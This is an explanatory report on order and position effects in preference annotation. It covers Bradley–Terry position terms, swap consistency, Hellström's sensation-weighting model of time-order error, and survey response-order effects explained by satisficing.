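# Order, position and sequence effects in human preference annotation

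## What order effects are and how they are measured

Preference annotation is the collection of human judgments, for use as data, about which item in a set is best or how good each item is. The items may be wines, violinists, translations or chatbot answers. An order effect is an influence on these judgments from how the items are arranged, such as which one the annotator saw first, where each appeared on the screen, or what the annotator judged just before. Psychologists, survey researchers and sports statisticians encountered these effects long before anyone used preference data to train a language model. They gave the effects different names, so this report defines its terms before discussing the evidence.

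### The annotation task and the reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical task. An annotator reads a prompt (a user's request to a language model) and two responses, scores each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and a few other qualities, and then says which is better and by how much. The six options range from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better. The researchers left out a draw because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences, but annotators could mark both responses as invalid. Most pairs went to at least three annotators. The researchers averaged the three closest answers and discarded pairs where these were far apart or the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

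Other projects use a five-step scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-step scale without one. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often reduce these grades to a record of which response won. They then use that record to train a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Developers use this number to train another language model to produce responses that score highly.

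Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by pairwise contests. It gives each item a score r and sets

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is about 73% and σ(2) is about 88%. The score difference equals the log-odds that i wins, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that i wins. Only score differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training minimises −log σ(r of the chosen response − r of the rejected one), averaged over the dataset. Each pair raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, most strongly when the reward model had scored the rejected response higher.

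This loss does not account for the position in which a response was shown. If an annotator picked a response because it was on the left, that choice is still used in training as evidence of the response's quality.

### The position term

The simplest repair to the formula adds one number:

P(first chosen) = σ(Δ + δ).

Here Δ is the first item's score minus the second's, and δ, the position term, is the amount that coming first adds to the log-odds of an item being chosen. When δ is zero, position has no influence. A positive δ means primacy, an advantage for the earlier item, and a negative δ means recency, an advantage for the later one. In a side-by-side display, "first" usually means the item on the left.

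If δ is 0.2, the first of two equally good responses wins 55% of the time rather than 50%. If the first response is much better, with Δ = 2, the same δ raises its chance of winning only from 88% to 90%. A given δ therefore changes the win rate more when the responses are close in quality, which matters for every measurement that follows. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* reports a similar pattern in perception. When subjects had to pick the correct one of two images, their bias towards one alternative shrank as the images became easier to tell apart.

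Sports statisticians have long used the same term for home advantage. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) adds it to the difference in merit between the home and away teams. An older version by Davidson and Beaver (1977), described in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, multiplies the first item's strength by a factor γ, so that p = γπᵢ/(γπᵢ + πⱼ). Taking logarithms gives δ = ln γ, so a δ of 0.2 corresponds to a γ of about 1.22. The sign convention varies between authors. In *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), a negative value favours the item with the advantage.

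Whether a single δ fits a whole dataset has to be tested. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, built a model for chess tournaments in which the order effect can grow with the players' strength. Order effects may also differ between annotators, and a single δ can then average over effects in opposite directions.

### Four influences under one name

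The phrase "order effect" runs together at least four things, and a cure for one may leave the others as they were.

A **position effect** is a change in the chance that an annotator chooses an item, caused by the item's place in the display or its turn within one comparison. The term δ describes this effect. Swapping the two responses gives the advantage to the other one.

A **serial position effect** occurs when people judge items one at a time and an item's place in the sequence affects how they judge it. The same essay may get a different mark if it is third in a stack than if it is thirtieth. The effect mainly influences ratings, because both responses in a pairwise task appear at the same point in the sequence.

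**Carry-over** is the influence of the preceding item, or of the label the annotator gave it, on the next judgment. The new judgment may shift towards the previous one (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). For example, an average essay read third may get a high score after a terrible essay and a low score after a brilliant one, even though it is third both times.

**Drift** is a change in the annotator over time, such as a loosening standard, falling accuracy or faster clicking. It is hard to separate from serial position in one unbroken sequence, because an annotator who reaches the thirtieth essay has also read twenty-nine others. Breaks in the work help, because an annotator who opens a new stack after two hours is reading a first essay again, but with two hours of work behind them. Drift need not favour any item, since a tired annotator who starts guessing makes the data noisier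 without consistently moving any item up or down. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts people's preferences among the field's open problems.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate such influences. The judges were three commercial language models, which accepted or rejected 30 research proposals one after another in 200 shuffled batches, but the same method would work for people. In the model's simplest version, the log-odds of acceptance are the sum of four parts: the proposal's quality, an amount β if the judge accepted the previous proposal, an amount for being first in the batch, and a strictness that varies from batch to batch. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Some gap could arise without any carry-over, because every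 batch contained each proposal exactly once, so the proposals remaining after an acceptance tend to be slightly weaker. But the fitted β, which accounts for each proposal's quality, was negative for all three judges. This is a contrast effect, in which accepting one proposal lowers the odds of accepting the next. The strictness term is the closest to drift, but it is constant within a batch, so a standard that changes gradually during a session would need its own term.

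An anchor is a label, score or number that the annotator sees before or during a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards itself. A displayed anchor belongs to none of the four. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, five volunteers compared pairs of animated movements, and the interface showed a task score above each animation as a reference for ambiguous pairs. Swapping the animations would not cancel any pull from those scores, because each score moves with its animation. The scores did not always decide the choice, since in comparisons like one that the study illustrates, most volunteers preferred the movement with the lower score, which could look clumsy to a viewer.

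### Position share and swap consistency

Studies mostly report position effects using two simple statistics. Position share is the fraction of all choices that go to a given position. Swap consistency is the fraction of pairs for which the same item wins when the two positions are exchanged. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this "position consistency" in *Judging the Judges*, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports its complement, the percentage of pairs in which a judge prefers the same position both times.

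Either number can mislead on its own. For example, three panels of annotators could judge pairs of equally good responses. Each annotator would see each pair twice, once in each order, and must choose one response each time.

| Panel | Choices going to the left | Swap consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Half always choose left, half always choose right | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
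| Everyone has a stable favourite, but favourites differ | 50% | 100% |

All three panels have the same position share, but position determines every choice in the first panel and none in the third, where choices differ only because people have different tastes. A researcher who looked only at position share would report no position effect in any of the panels.

Swap consistency separates these panels, but it doesn't show whether annotators favor the same side, and it changes little when the bias is mild. If every annotator always chose left, swap consistency would be 0%, just as in the first row, and only the position share of 100% would show that they all favored the same side. Annotators who choose left 60% of the time between equal responses have a swap consistency of 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), close to the 50% expected from coin-flippers, but their position share of 60% shows the bias more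 clearly.

The table's figures also depend on the same person judging both orders. If two different people, drawn at random from the panel, judged one order each, every row would show 50% and 50%. In the first panel, two people with opposite position habits would choose the same item, two with similar habits would choose different items, and the two pairings are equally likely. People with stable but differing tastes would also agree only half the time. If the dataset records who made each choice, a researcher can still identify the first panel by calculating each annotator's position share. Over many pairs, this is 0% or 100% for everyone in that panel and about 50% for everyone in the other two. Distinguishing coin-flippers from people with stable tastes requires repeated judgments of the same pair or a visible pattern in what each person likes.

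The other complication is plain inconsistency. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) calculated how many reversals it can produce. A judge who ignores position and picks a favourite with probability p each time reverses the verdict after a swap with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge who ignores content and picks the first position with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A reversal rate above 50% (swap consistency below 50%) is therefore a sign of order dependence, provided that the judge must choose and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. A lower reversal rate fits either noise or a milder position bias. Of the four families of AI judges they tested, Gemma reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first position about 88% of the time. Llama reversed on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%,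 and those rates alone cannot distinguish noise from position bias.

People's preferences vary enough between repeated judgments to complicate the measurement of order effects. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of the same stored responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ignoring the middle option on the scale, people who pick their favourite four times in five would repeat their choice 68% of the time. If annotators in a similar task chose the same response 68% of the time after the order was swapped, that would be weak evidence of a position effect. The useful comparison is with a second judgment in the original order. Shi and colleagues therefore check how often a judge repeats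 its answer to an identical query before they interpret the results of a swap.

The mix of easy and hard pairs also affects both statistics. Even with no position effect, the Bradley–Terry model gives a swap consistency of 50% for equal items and 79% for items two points apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues on similar grounds that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency in AI judges, and that a well-calibrated judge would often show the same inconsistency. Position share also depends on how close the items are. With δ at 0.2, the first position wins 55% of contests between equal items but, when the better item comes first half the time, only 52% of contests between items two points apart. Two datasets can therefore differ in position share merely because one contains harder choices.

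The 50% benchmark for chance agreement doesn't hold when judges can call ties, as *mimeo* (2026) notes. A judge who calls a tie at random 80% of the time and otherwise flips a coin will agree with itself after a swap in 66% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²/2) without reading the responses. Reports are easier to read when they break the total down by which slot the judge favored. For AI judges, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports consistent verdicts in 64.8% of pairs, the first slot chosen in both orders in 15.0%, and the second slot chosen in both orders in 4.2%.

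### Why positions must not depend on content

In the formula σ(Δ + δ), the probability of choosing the first response depends only on the sum. If the first response wins 55% of the time, the responses may be equally good with δ = 0.2, or the first may be better by 0.2 with δ = 0. If every pair is shown in a single fixed order, no amount of data can distinguish these two cases. Researchers can measure a position effect from the data only if they assigned positions independently of content, so that better responses are as likely to come first as second.

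Wang and colleagues could not tell whether their own dataset had an order effect. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. They may have favoured what they read last, or stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness scores also tended to be higher for Response 2, but annotators gave those scores in the same task, so they fit both explanations. Outsiders are even less able to tell, because according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

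*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports an extreme case of the same confusion in a small network that Kirin had trained to pick the reply people preferred. The network was right on 94.9% of pairs when the preferred reply always came first, but on 19.2% when the replies were swapped. To separate the effects of content and order, Kirin scored every pair in both orders. Half the difference between the two scores is the part due to content, and half their sum is the part due to order, just as Δ + δ and −Δ + δ yield Δ and δ. The content part alone picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs.

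Researchers can separate the effects of position and content by randomizing the order of each pair or by showing every pair in both orders. If a dataset happens to contain both orders, they can also find the matching pairs afterwards. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of AI judges, found 7,114 cases in which one judge had seen the same two texts in both orders. For each case, it adds the first slot's win rates in the two orders and subtracts one. The expected result is zero for a judge that responds only to content, however unequal the texts are. If such a judge prefers one text 90% of the time, the first slot wins 90% of the time when that text is first and 10% of the time when it is second.

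The same condition applies to place in a sequence. If audition organisers schedule the strongest candidates last, late candidates will do well even if the jury ignores order.

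## Comparing one thing after another: time-order error and sensation weighting

In 1860, Gustav Fechner reported that people who compare two equal stimuli in succession do not reliably judge them equal. For example, the second of two identical weights may tend to feel heavier. Researchers call this the time-order error. It is positive when people overestimate the first stimulus relative to the second, and negative when they underestimate it. In a preference task, a positive error favors the first option (primacy) and a negative error favors the second (recency).

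A habit of answering can produce the same figures as an error in how people perceive or remember the tones. Someone who says "second" whenever they are unsure will seem to overestimate the second tone when asked which was longer, and to underestimate it when asked which was shorter. Someone who tends to say "longer" will seem to overestimate whichever tone the question asks about. An error in perception or memory should keep its direction however the question is put. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, describe two studies from the 1970s that tested this by varying the form of the answer, for instance by having people judge the second stimulus against the first or the first against the second. The error hardly changed.

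### The sensation-weighting model

Researchers have long known that time-order errors depend on the level of the stimuli. When the gap between stimuli is a couple of seconds or more, people usually underestimate the first of two strong stimuli and overestimate the first of two weak ones. Simple subtraction cannot explain this, because the perceived difference would be ψ₁ − ψ₂, where ψ (psi) is how strong each stimulus seems, and equal stimuli would seem equal in either order. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption about scores. The position term δ corrects it by adding a constant, but a constant cannot account for an error that changes with the level of the stimuli.

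Preferences can show the same pattern. In *Beware how you compare* (2013), Englund and Hellström describe a 1967 experiment in which the psychologist Koh played people pairs of musical excerpts that other listeners had rated as equally pleasant. People tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones, and the size of the effect varied linearly with the pleasantness of the pair.

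The sensation-weighting model, which the Swedish psychologist Åke Hellström developed from experiments on loudness in the 1970s, tries to explain this reversal. In the form that Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, applies to preferences, with one simplification, the perceived difference d is

d = k{[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)ψᵣ] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)ψᵣ]}.

The symbols have the following meanings:

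- ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the subjective magnitudes of the first and second stimulus, such as their loudness or attractiveness.
- ψᵣ is the reference level, a person's sense of what is ordinary, which they build up from earlier stimuli and from the surroundings. The simplification is to use one reference level for both stimuli, where the full model allows two.
- s₁ and s₂ are weights. A weight of 0.8 means that 80% of what enters the comparison comes from the stimulus itself and 20% from the reference level.
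- k converts the result into the units of the answer scale.

A positive d favours the first stimulus. The weights usually lie between 0 and 1, but the model does not require this. A weight above 1 gives the reference level a negative share, so the stimulus seems further from that level than it is.

Suppose that s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 1 and ψᵣ = 3. The comparison then uses the second item's value unchanged and the first item's value moved a fifth of the way towards 3.

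| Value of both items | First item as compared | Second item as compared | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 | 5 | −0.4k |
| 2 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 | 2 | +0.2k |

The first item a judge sees loses some of its appeal or badness, so the judge favours the second of two good items and the first of two poor ones.

The same reasoning covers items of unequal value. Let their values be x and y. The difference between the first item and the second is then

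x first: k[s₁x − s₂y + (s₂ − s₁)ψᵣ]

y first: k[s₁y − s₂x + (s₂ − s₁)ψᵣ].

As before, half the sum of the two lines is the part due to order. It comes to

k(s₁ − s₂)[(x + y)/2 − ψᵣ].

The order effect is therefore the difference between the weights, multiplied by the distance of the pair's average from the reference level. It is zero if the weights are equal or if the pair's average equals the reference level. Items worth 5 and 4 average 4.5, which is 1.5 from the reference level, so with the weights above their order effect is −0.2k × 1.5, or −0.3k.

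An effect like this may not show up in the overall share of choices won by each position. If d is in log-odds and k is 1, the first of two items worth 5 wins 40% of the time, and the first of two items worth 2 wins 55% of the time. In a dataset with twice as many of the poorer pairs as the better ones, the first position would win 50% of all choices, even though order affected every comparison. A researcher would have to split the pairs by quality to detect the effect.

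Later versions of the model add a constant, b, for any influence that does not come from the weighting, such as a habit of answering "first". This constant serves the same purpose as δ.

### Colour patterns and jingles

Koh's listeners heard excerpts lasting 15 seconds or a minute, always about six seconds apart, and the excerpts were matched using other people's ratings. Hellström wanted to know whether the pattern would hold for shorter stimuli and different gaps, using values measured separately for each person.

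In the first experiment, 32 psychology students compared five patterns, each a rectangle divided into four blocks of two alternating colours. Each pattern appeared for 0.1 seconds, with a gap of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 or 2.7 seconds between the two patterns in a pair. Each student saw every pair in both orders and at every gap, for a total of 80 trials, and pressed a key for "first", "second" or "cannot decide". In the second experiment, 30 people compared five seven-note jingles in the same way, with gaps of 0.5 to 4 seconds.

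Hellström calculated how much each person valued each pattern or jingle from how often that person chose it. Because every pair appeared in both orders, position could not distort these values. He then scored each answer as +100 for the first item, −100 for the second and 0 for "cannot decide", and estimated how strongly the score depended on each item's value. The second item's value had the larger influence in both experiments (p = 0.021 for the patterns and p = 0.010 for the jingles). People also chose the second item slightly more often on average, but the difference was not distinguishable from zero in either experiment.

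Results from larger groups show why the average time-order error is uninformative. When 80 people compared jingles, each additional point of value (on a scale from −16 to +16) moved the score by 5.80 for the second jingle and by 4.20 for the first. The time-order error averaged only −1.09 on the ±100 scale, but it fell clearly as the value of the pair rose, from positive for disliked jingles to negative for liked ones. When 79 people compared colour patterns, the corresponding weights were 5.32 and 4.68, the average error was +0.40, and the error again fell as value rose.

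These effects are small. The formula gives an order effect of about −8 for a pair of jingles that averages five points above the reference level, which is a split of roughly 46% to 54% in favour of the second. For colour patterns the split would be about 48% to 52%. When people saw the same patterns side by side instead of one after the other, the left and right patterns had nearly equal weight.

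The reference level is harder to determine than the weights. On a scale where the average item is zero by definition, its estimates in the original experiments were −3.93 for the patterns and −2.12 for the jingles. Hellström attributed these low values to the dull background that people also took in, a grey screen with the patterns and the rumble of the computer's fan with the jingles. The larger colour-pattern study makes this explanation doubtful, because its two groups had estimates of −0.99 and +2.06 although both saw the same patterns in the same kind of room. The cause of the difference is unknown.

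### Loudness, line length and duration

The model came from a 1979 loudness experiment that combined 16 pairs of loudness levels with 16 combinations of tone length and gap. Twelve listeners took part in each timing condition. For every condition, the fitted equation had a weight for the first tone, a weight for the second and a constant. The constant could be predicted closely from the two weights, as the model requires, since its constant is k(s₂ − s₁)ψᵣ when both tones share a reference level. A constant that reflected only a habit of answering could have taken any value, whatever the weights were. Hellström and colleagues report that using this relationship reduced the number of fitted quantities from 49 to 36, while the unexplained variance rose only from 3.5% to 4.9%. The estimated reference levels were about 67 and 68 decibels, a little below the average tone level of nearly 70. More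 of the comparisons were therefore above the reference level than below it, which helps explain why researchers have mostly found negative time-order errors.

When tones and gaps both lasted at least a second, the second tone had more influence on the answer. When tones lasted 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and gaps 0.1 to 0.7 seconds, the first had much more. Similarly, when 39 students compared two lines, each shown for a tenth of a second, the first line had more weight after short gaps and the second after longer ones. Under the model, reversing the weights should also reverse the relation between the error and the level of the stimuli, so that people now overestimate the first of two long lines, as they did at the shorter gaps.

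Unequal weights should also make it easier for people to detect a change in the item with the greater weight. In the worked example, improving the second item by one point changes d by k, while improving the first by one point changes it by only 0.8k. A constant habit of answering gives no reason to expect this difference, because it adds the same amount whichever item changes.

Hellström and Rammsayer (2015), in *Time-order errors and standard-position effects in duration discrimination*, looked for such a difference in judgments of time. In their first experiment, 112 students judged which of two intervals was longer. One interval was a fixed standard of 0.1 or 1 second, and a computer adjusted the other to find the smallest difference each student could detect 75% of the time. Students mostly detected smaller differences when the standard came first, which means the second interval had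 more weight. With the 0.1-second standard, however, they detected smaller differences when the standard came second if the intervals were bursts of noise or gaps between two flashes.

The reversal was not stable, however. In their second experiment, which used only bursts of noise, it appeared for standards of 215 and 464 milliseconds but not for 100 milliseconds. Hellström and colleagues tried again in 2020 with two new groups, and analysed results from 61 and 50 people. They estimated the ratio s₁/s₂, which is below 1 when the second interval has more weight:

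| Standard | Bursts of noise | Gaps between flashes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 215 ms | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 464 ms | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 ms | 0.82 | 0.59 |

When the researchers tested each duration separately, only the one-second ratios differed clearly from 1. They found further support for a reversal at short durations in how results varied between people, but the evidence that the second interval carries more weight at one second is much stronger.

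Their third experiment tested the model more stringently by deliberately changing the reference level. The earlier experiments had used a single standard in each block of trials, but this one mixed standards of 100 and 215 milliseconds in the same block, or standards of 464 and 1,000. According to the model, mixing the standards should shift the reference level for the first interval, and the time-order error with it. The time-order error shifted as predicted. This result supports the model more strongly than a good fit to existing data would, because the researchers had derived the shift from the model before they compared the results.

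### Rival explanations

Some researchers, including Alcalá Quintana and García Pérez (2011), still attribute most of the time-order error to response bias. Their paper, *A model for the time-order error in contrast discrimination*, starts from the standard assumption that order should not affect the comparison itself. People in these experiments often have to choose even when they cannot tell the stimuli apart, and if their guesses favour one position, they produce a time-order error even when their perception is not distorted.

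Guessing of this kind would not favour the second of two good items and the first of two bad ones. The colour-pattern and jingle experiments also offered a "cannot decide" key, so nobody had to guess. Response bias therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it does seem to be part of it. In the duration experiments of 2020, Hellström and colleagues estimated an average bias towards "first interval longer" equal to about 3.5% of the standard's length. Differences in response bias accounted for about 24% of the variation in the results with noises and 18% with flashes, compared with about 10% in each for differences in the reference level. Keeping the standard fixed within each block limited the role of the reference level, but an annotation project would be unwise to assume that response bias is negligible.

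Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found a preference for the first option that looks more like a constant. When people saw two consumer items in quick succession, they were more likely to choose the first. They also favoured the first when the options had a negative meaning, such as a criminal, which Carney and Banaji included to test whether coming first merely exaggerates how good or bad something seems. Greater weight on the first item would explain the result for consumer goods, but it should have made the first of two unattractive options less popular. The sensation-weighting model fits this finding only if its constant b favours the first item or if the reference level was below even the unattractive options.

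An older explanation is that the memory of the first stimulus fades before the second arrives. But people overestimate the first stimulus when both are weak, so fading can't simply make it seem weaker. The length of the gap also affected preferences less than fading would suggest. In the smaller jingle experiment, the second item outweighed the first by more after longer gaps, but neither the larger jingle study nor the colour-pattern studies found a reliable change.

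Memory may still matter, because a person who only half remembers how good the first jingle was can fill the gap with how good jingles usually are, which pulls the first item towards the reference level. Hellström argues that this makes comparisons more accurate overall, because an average is a better guide than a noisy or missing memory. The time-order error would then be a side effect of the substitution. In *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size*, Patching, Englund and Hellström developed the idea by treating a comparison as a gradual accumulation of noisy information about the difference between two stimuli. They found that the imbalance between the weights varied from person to person, along with how much information people could process. Forgetting does not explain why the first of two very brief tones sometimes counts for more. One suggestion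 is that people are still processing the first tone when the second arrives, so they take in less of the second.

A third group of explanations is based on adaptation: people get used to a certain level of stimulation and judge new stimuli against it. In 1954 Michels and Helson proposed that people compare the second stimulus with a blend of the first stimulus and the level they have adapted to. This is the sensation-weighting model with s₂ fixed at 1, as in the worked example. A more recent version, the internal reference model, replaces the adapted level with a running average. On each trial the person updates the average to g times the first stimulus plus (1 − g) times the old average, where g is between 0 and 1, and compares the second stimulus with the result. Both models imply that the second stimulus always has more weight, so cases where the first has more would be evidence against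 them. These cases occur mostly with brief stimuli in quick succession, and they do not appear consistently when people compare durations. For slow comparisons, which include most annotation work, the adaptation models describe the weights about as well.

None of these accounts covers a person who can look back at both items, as an annotator usually can. Englund and Hellström studied this situation with pairs of printed words such as "apple" and "pear" or "headache" and "stomach ache". In an earlier study they had placed the words at the left and right edges of a page, with statements such as "I like much more than" between them, so that the left-hand word was always the subject of the sentence. Readers tended to prefer the left-hand word when both were attractive and the right-hand word when both were unattractive. This is the opposite of the result for jingles, and in the model it means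 the first item had more weight.

They tested whether the layout or the grammar caused the effect. In the new version, 168 people saw the words at the left and right as before, but marked their preference with arrows that pointed to one word or the other, so neither word was the subject of a sentence. The effect disappeared. A second experiment placed the words one above the other and restored the original statements, and the effect returned.

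Englund and Hellström conclude that the direction of the comparison was responsible, probably because people comparing A with B pay more attention to A. A related theory is that people look for A's distinctive features in B. Good features that B lacks then count in A's favour, and bad features that B lacks count against A. If this carries over to longer texts, asking how much better Response 1 is than Response 2 could produce different answers from asking the reverse, even with both responses in the same places on the screen.

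Ordinary questions can produce much larger order effects than the laboratory tasks. Hellström describes a 1995 study in which 35% of students found tennis more exciting than soccer when the question named tennis first, and 77% did so when it named soccer first. Asked about their school teachers, 55% found the men more empathic when the question named men first, but only 12% did when it named women first. Hellström suggested that the second item had more weight in both cases, and that the effects went in opposite directions because sports are more popular than average and teachers less so. But he assumed those levels of popularity rather than measuring them. In the later word-pair experiments, the subject of the sentence had more weight, rather than the second item named. The model can fit either pattern afterwards because it leaves both weights free. To predict which response an annotator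 will favour, a researcher also needs evidence about which response will have more weight and where that annotator's reference level lies.

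## Choosing from a list of answers: response order in surveys and the satisficing explanation

A pollster can ask people whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country, or ask the same question with crime first. If the distribution of answers differs between comparable groups given the two versions, the question has a response-order effect. Survey researchers have run hundreds of randomized experiments on how people choose from a list, which is also what annotators do when they pick the best of four chatbot responses or a grade from "much better" to "much worse".

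The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether people see or hear the list. In *Response Order Effects*, Duffy says studies usually find that people favour the top of a list they can see and the end of a list an interviewer reads out. The satisficing explanation attributes both patterns to a single habit.

### Settling for an acceptable answer

To satisfice is to settle for the first acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon described the habit in the 1950s, and in 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick made it the basis of a theory of how people answer survey questions. For a list of answers, the theory has three premises:

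1. People consider the options one after another.
2. They look for reasons to accept each option more than for reasons to reject it.
3. They stop at the first option that seems good enough if the question is hard, if they lack the skills to think it through, or if they don't care enough to try.

Stopping at the first acceptable option can produce an order effect. Suppose two options are equally good and a respondent has an 80% chance of finding each one acceptable. Respondents who stop at the first acceptable option, and choose at random if neither is acceptable, pick the option listed first 82% of the time. If one respondent in five behaves like this and order has no influence on the rest, the option listed first gets about 56% of the answers. But if each option has only a 20% chance of being acceptable, even respondents who stop early pick the one listed first just 52% of the time. On this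 version of the theory, primacy should be strong among attractive options and fade among unattractive ones. The sensation-weighting model instead predicts that the effect changes direction.

The premises lead to primacy when people read a list from the top. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) explains recency in lists that people hear. Each new option interrupts any thought about the one before it, until the interviewer stops talking. People then have the last option in mind, so they consider it first, find reasons to accept it and give the others less attention. It is also the easiest to remember.

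Two long chatbot responses on a screen fall between these cases. The annotator can look back at both, as with a printed list, but may have started reading the first several minutes before finishing the second. It is unclear from the theory which response should benefit from its position.

### Lists that people read

In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) tested the prediction for printed lists in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. The analysis covers 905 people who saw the standard card and 446 who saw the same list in reverse order.

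| Quality | Place on standard card | Chose it, standard card | Place on reversed card | Chose it, reversed card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 19.1% | 12 | 14.6% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Is considerate | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is interested in how things happen | 12 | 17.9% | 2 | 24.9% |
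| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

All six qualities near the ends of the card were chosen more often when they came early. The share choosing honesty changed by the most percentage points, but good manners changed more in relative terms, with the odds of someone choosing it about three times as high when it came first. It fell from fifth most popular on the standard card to eleventh on the reversed one. The share choosing sound judgment, which stayed near the middle of the card, hardly changed.

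The theory also predicts who should be most affected. Krosnick and Alwin compared people who had no college education and got at most six words right on a ten-word vocabulary test with people who had some college education and got at least seven right. Order made a significant difference for all six qualities at the ends of the card in the first group, but for only one in the second. Sample size explains part of the difference between the groups, but four of the six shifts were also substantially larger in the first group.

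Cards were not assigned purely at random, and people who saw the standard card were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Order made almost no difference on the next question, which asked for the three least important qualities, and this result is harder to explain. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that people knew the list by then and had three fewer items to choose from. It may also matter that many of these choices were easy, since about 75% of people in both groups named "acts like a boy" or "acts like a girl" among the least important.

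Changing the order affected how often people chose each quality much more than it affected how their choices were related. With both cards, the answers reflected the same underlying contrast between people who valued obedience and good manners and people who valued judgment and curiosity. But the contrast's correlation with income was −0.27 with the standard card and −0.46 with the reversed one, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A researcher studying income and values might therefore have reported a noticeably different relationship with the other card.

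These results show which options people chose but not which ones they considered. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded people's eye movements as they answered a web survey. People spent more time looking at the first few options than at those near the end, and tended to choose the early ones regardless of their content. They also seldom opened definitions that were one click away or looked at options that were hidden at first, and some people took these shortcuts more than others. This is good evidence that attention declines down a list, but weaker evidence of why. People might look less at later options because they have already found an acceptable answer, or because the earlier options have left them with too much to think about.

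### Questions that people hear

Holbrook and colleagues analysed 548 experiments from 149 telephone surveys that Gallup conducted between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two possible answers, and interviewers read them in one order to a random half of the respondents and in the reverse order to the others. They measured the effect of order as the percentage who chose an answer when it came last minus the percentage who chose it when it came first.

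The average effect favoured the last answer by 2.19 percentage points. For two equally popular answers, that is a split of about 51.1% to 48.9%, or a position term δ of roughly −0.04. Recency was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments. Primacy was significant in only 1.8%, no more than chance could produce.

Most of the experiments showed no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that order did not matter. The average experiment had 853 respondents. With half of them in each group, a shift must reach nearly seven percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so a single poll would usually miss a two-point effect.

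The recency effect was larger where the theory predicts more satisficing. It averaged 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had, and 0.57 among those with at least some college education. It was also larger for questions with more sentences, longer sentences and longer words. This difficulty made a large difference in the two less educated groups and hardly any among people who had been to college, which fits the theory's claim that people take shortcuts when a task is hard for them. Recency also grew slightly with each question already asked in the interview, as it would if fatigue encourages satisficing.

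The wording of a question can affect when people start to think about an answer. Holbrook and colleagues compared questions that begin "Which of the following" with questions that seem complete before the options are given, such as one that asks how people feel about President Clinton and then whether he is trustworthy or dangerous. Someone who forms an opinion after the first sentence may listen only for an option that matches it. After adjusting for other features of the questions, they found that recency was 1.54 points smaller for questions that seem complete before the options.

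They also timed interviewers' pauses in recordings of a pilot survey. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after such an opening sentence, compared with 0.32 seconds between the options of a question without one. The difference was small and marginally significant, and the comparison involved only one question of each type, so the result gives the explanation only slight support.

The smaller average also does not prove that people thought more carefully. Holbrook and colleagues point out that some might have favoured the first answer and others the last, which would cancel out in the average. Each respondent heard the question in only one order, so the data cannot rule this out.

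### Names on a ballot

A ballot is another list that people read, and choosing from it can be hard work. Miller and Krosnick (1998) note in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* that Californians have routinely voted on a dozen ballot measures at once, on subjects from insurance reform to the confidentiality of AIDS tests. Voters who know little about the candidates might well settle for the first acceptable name.

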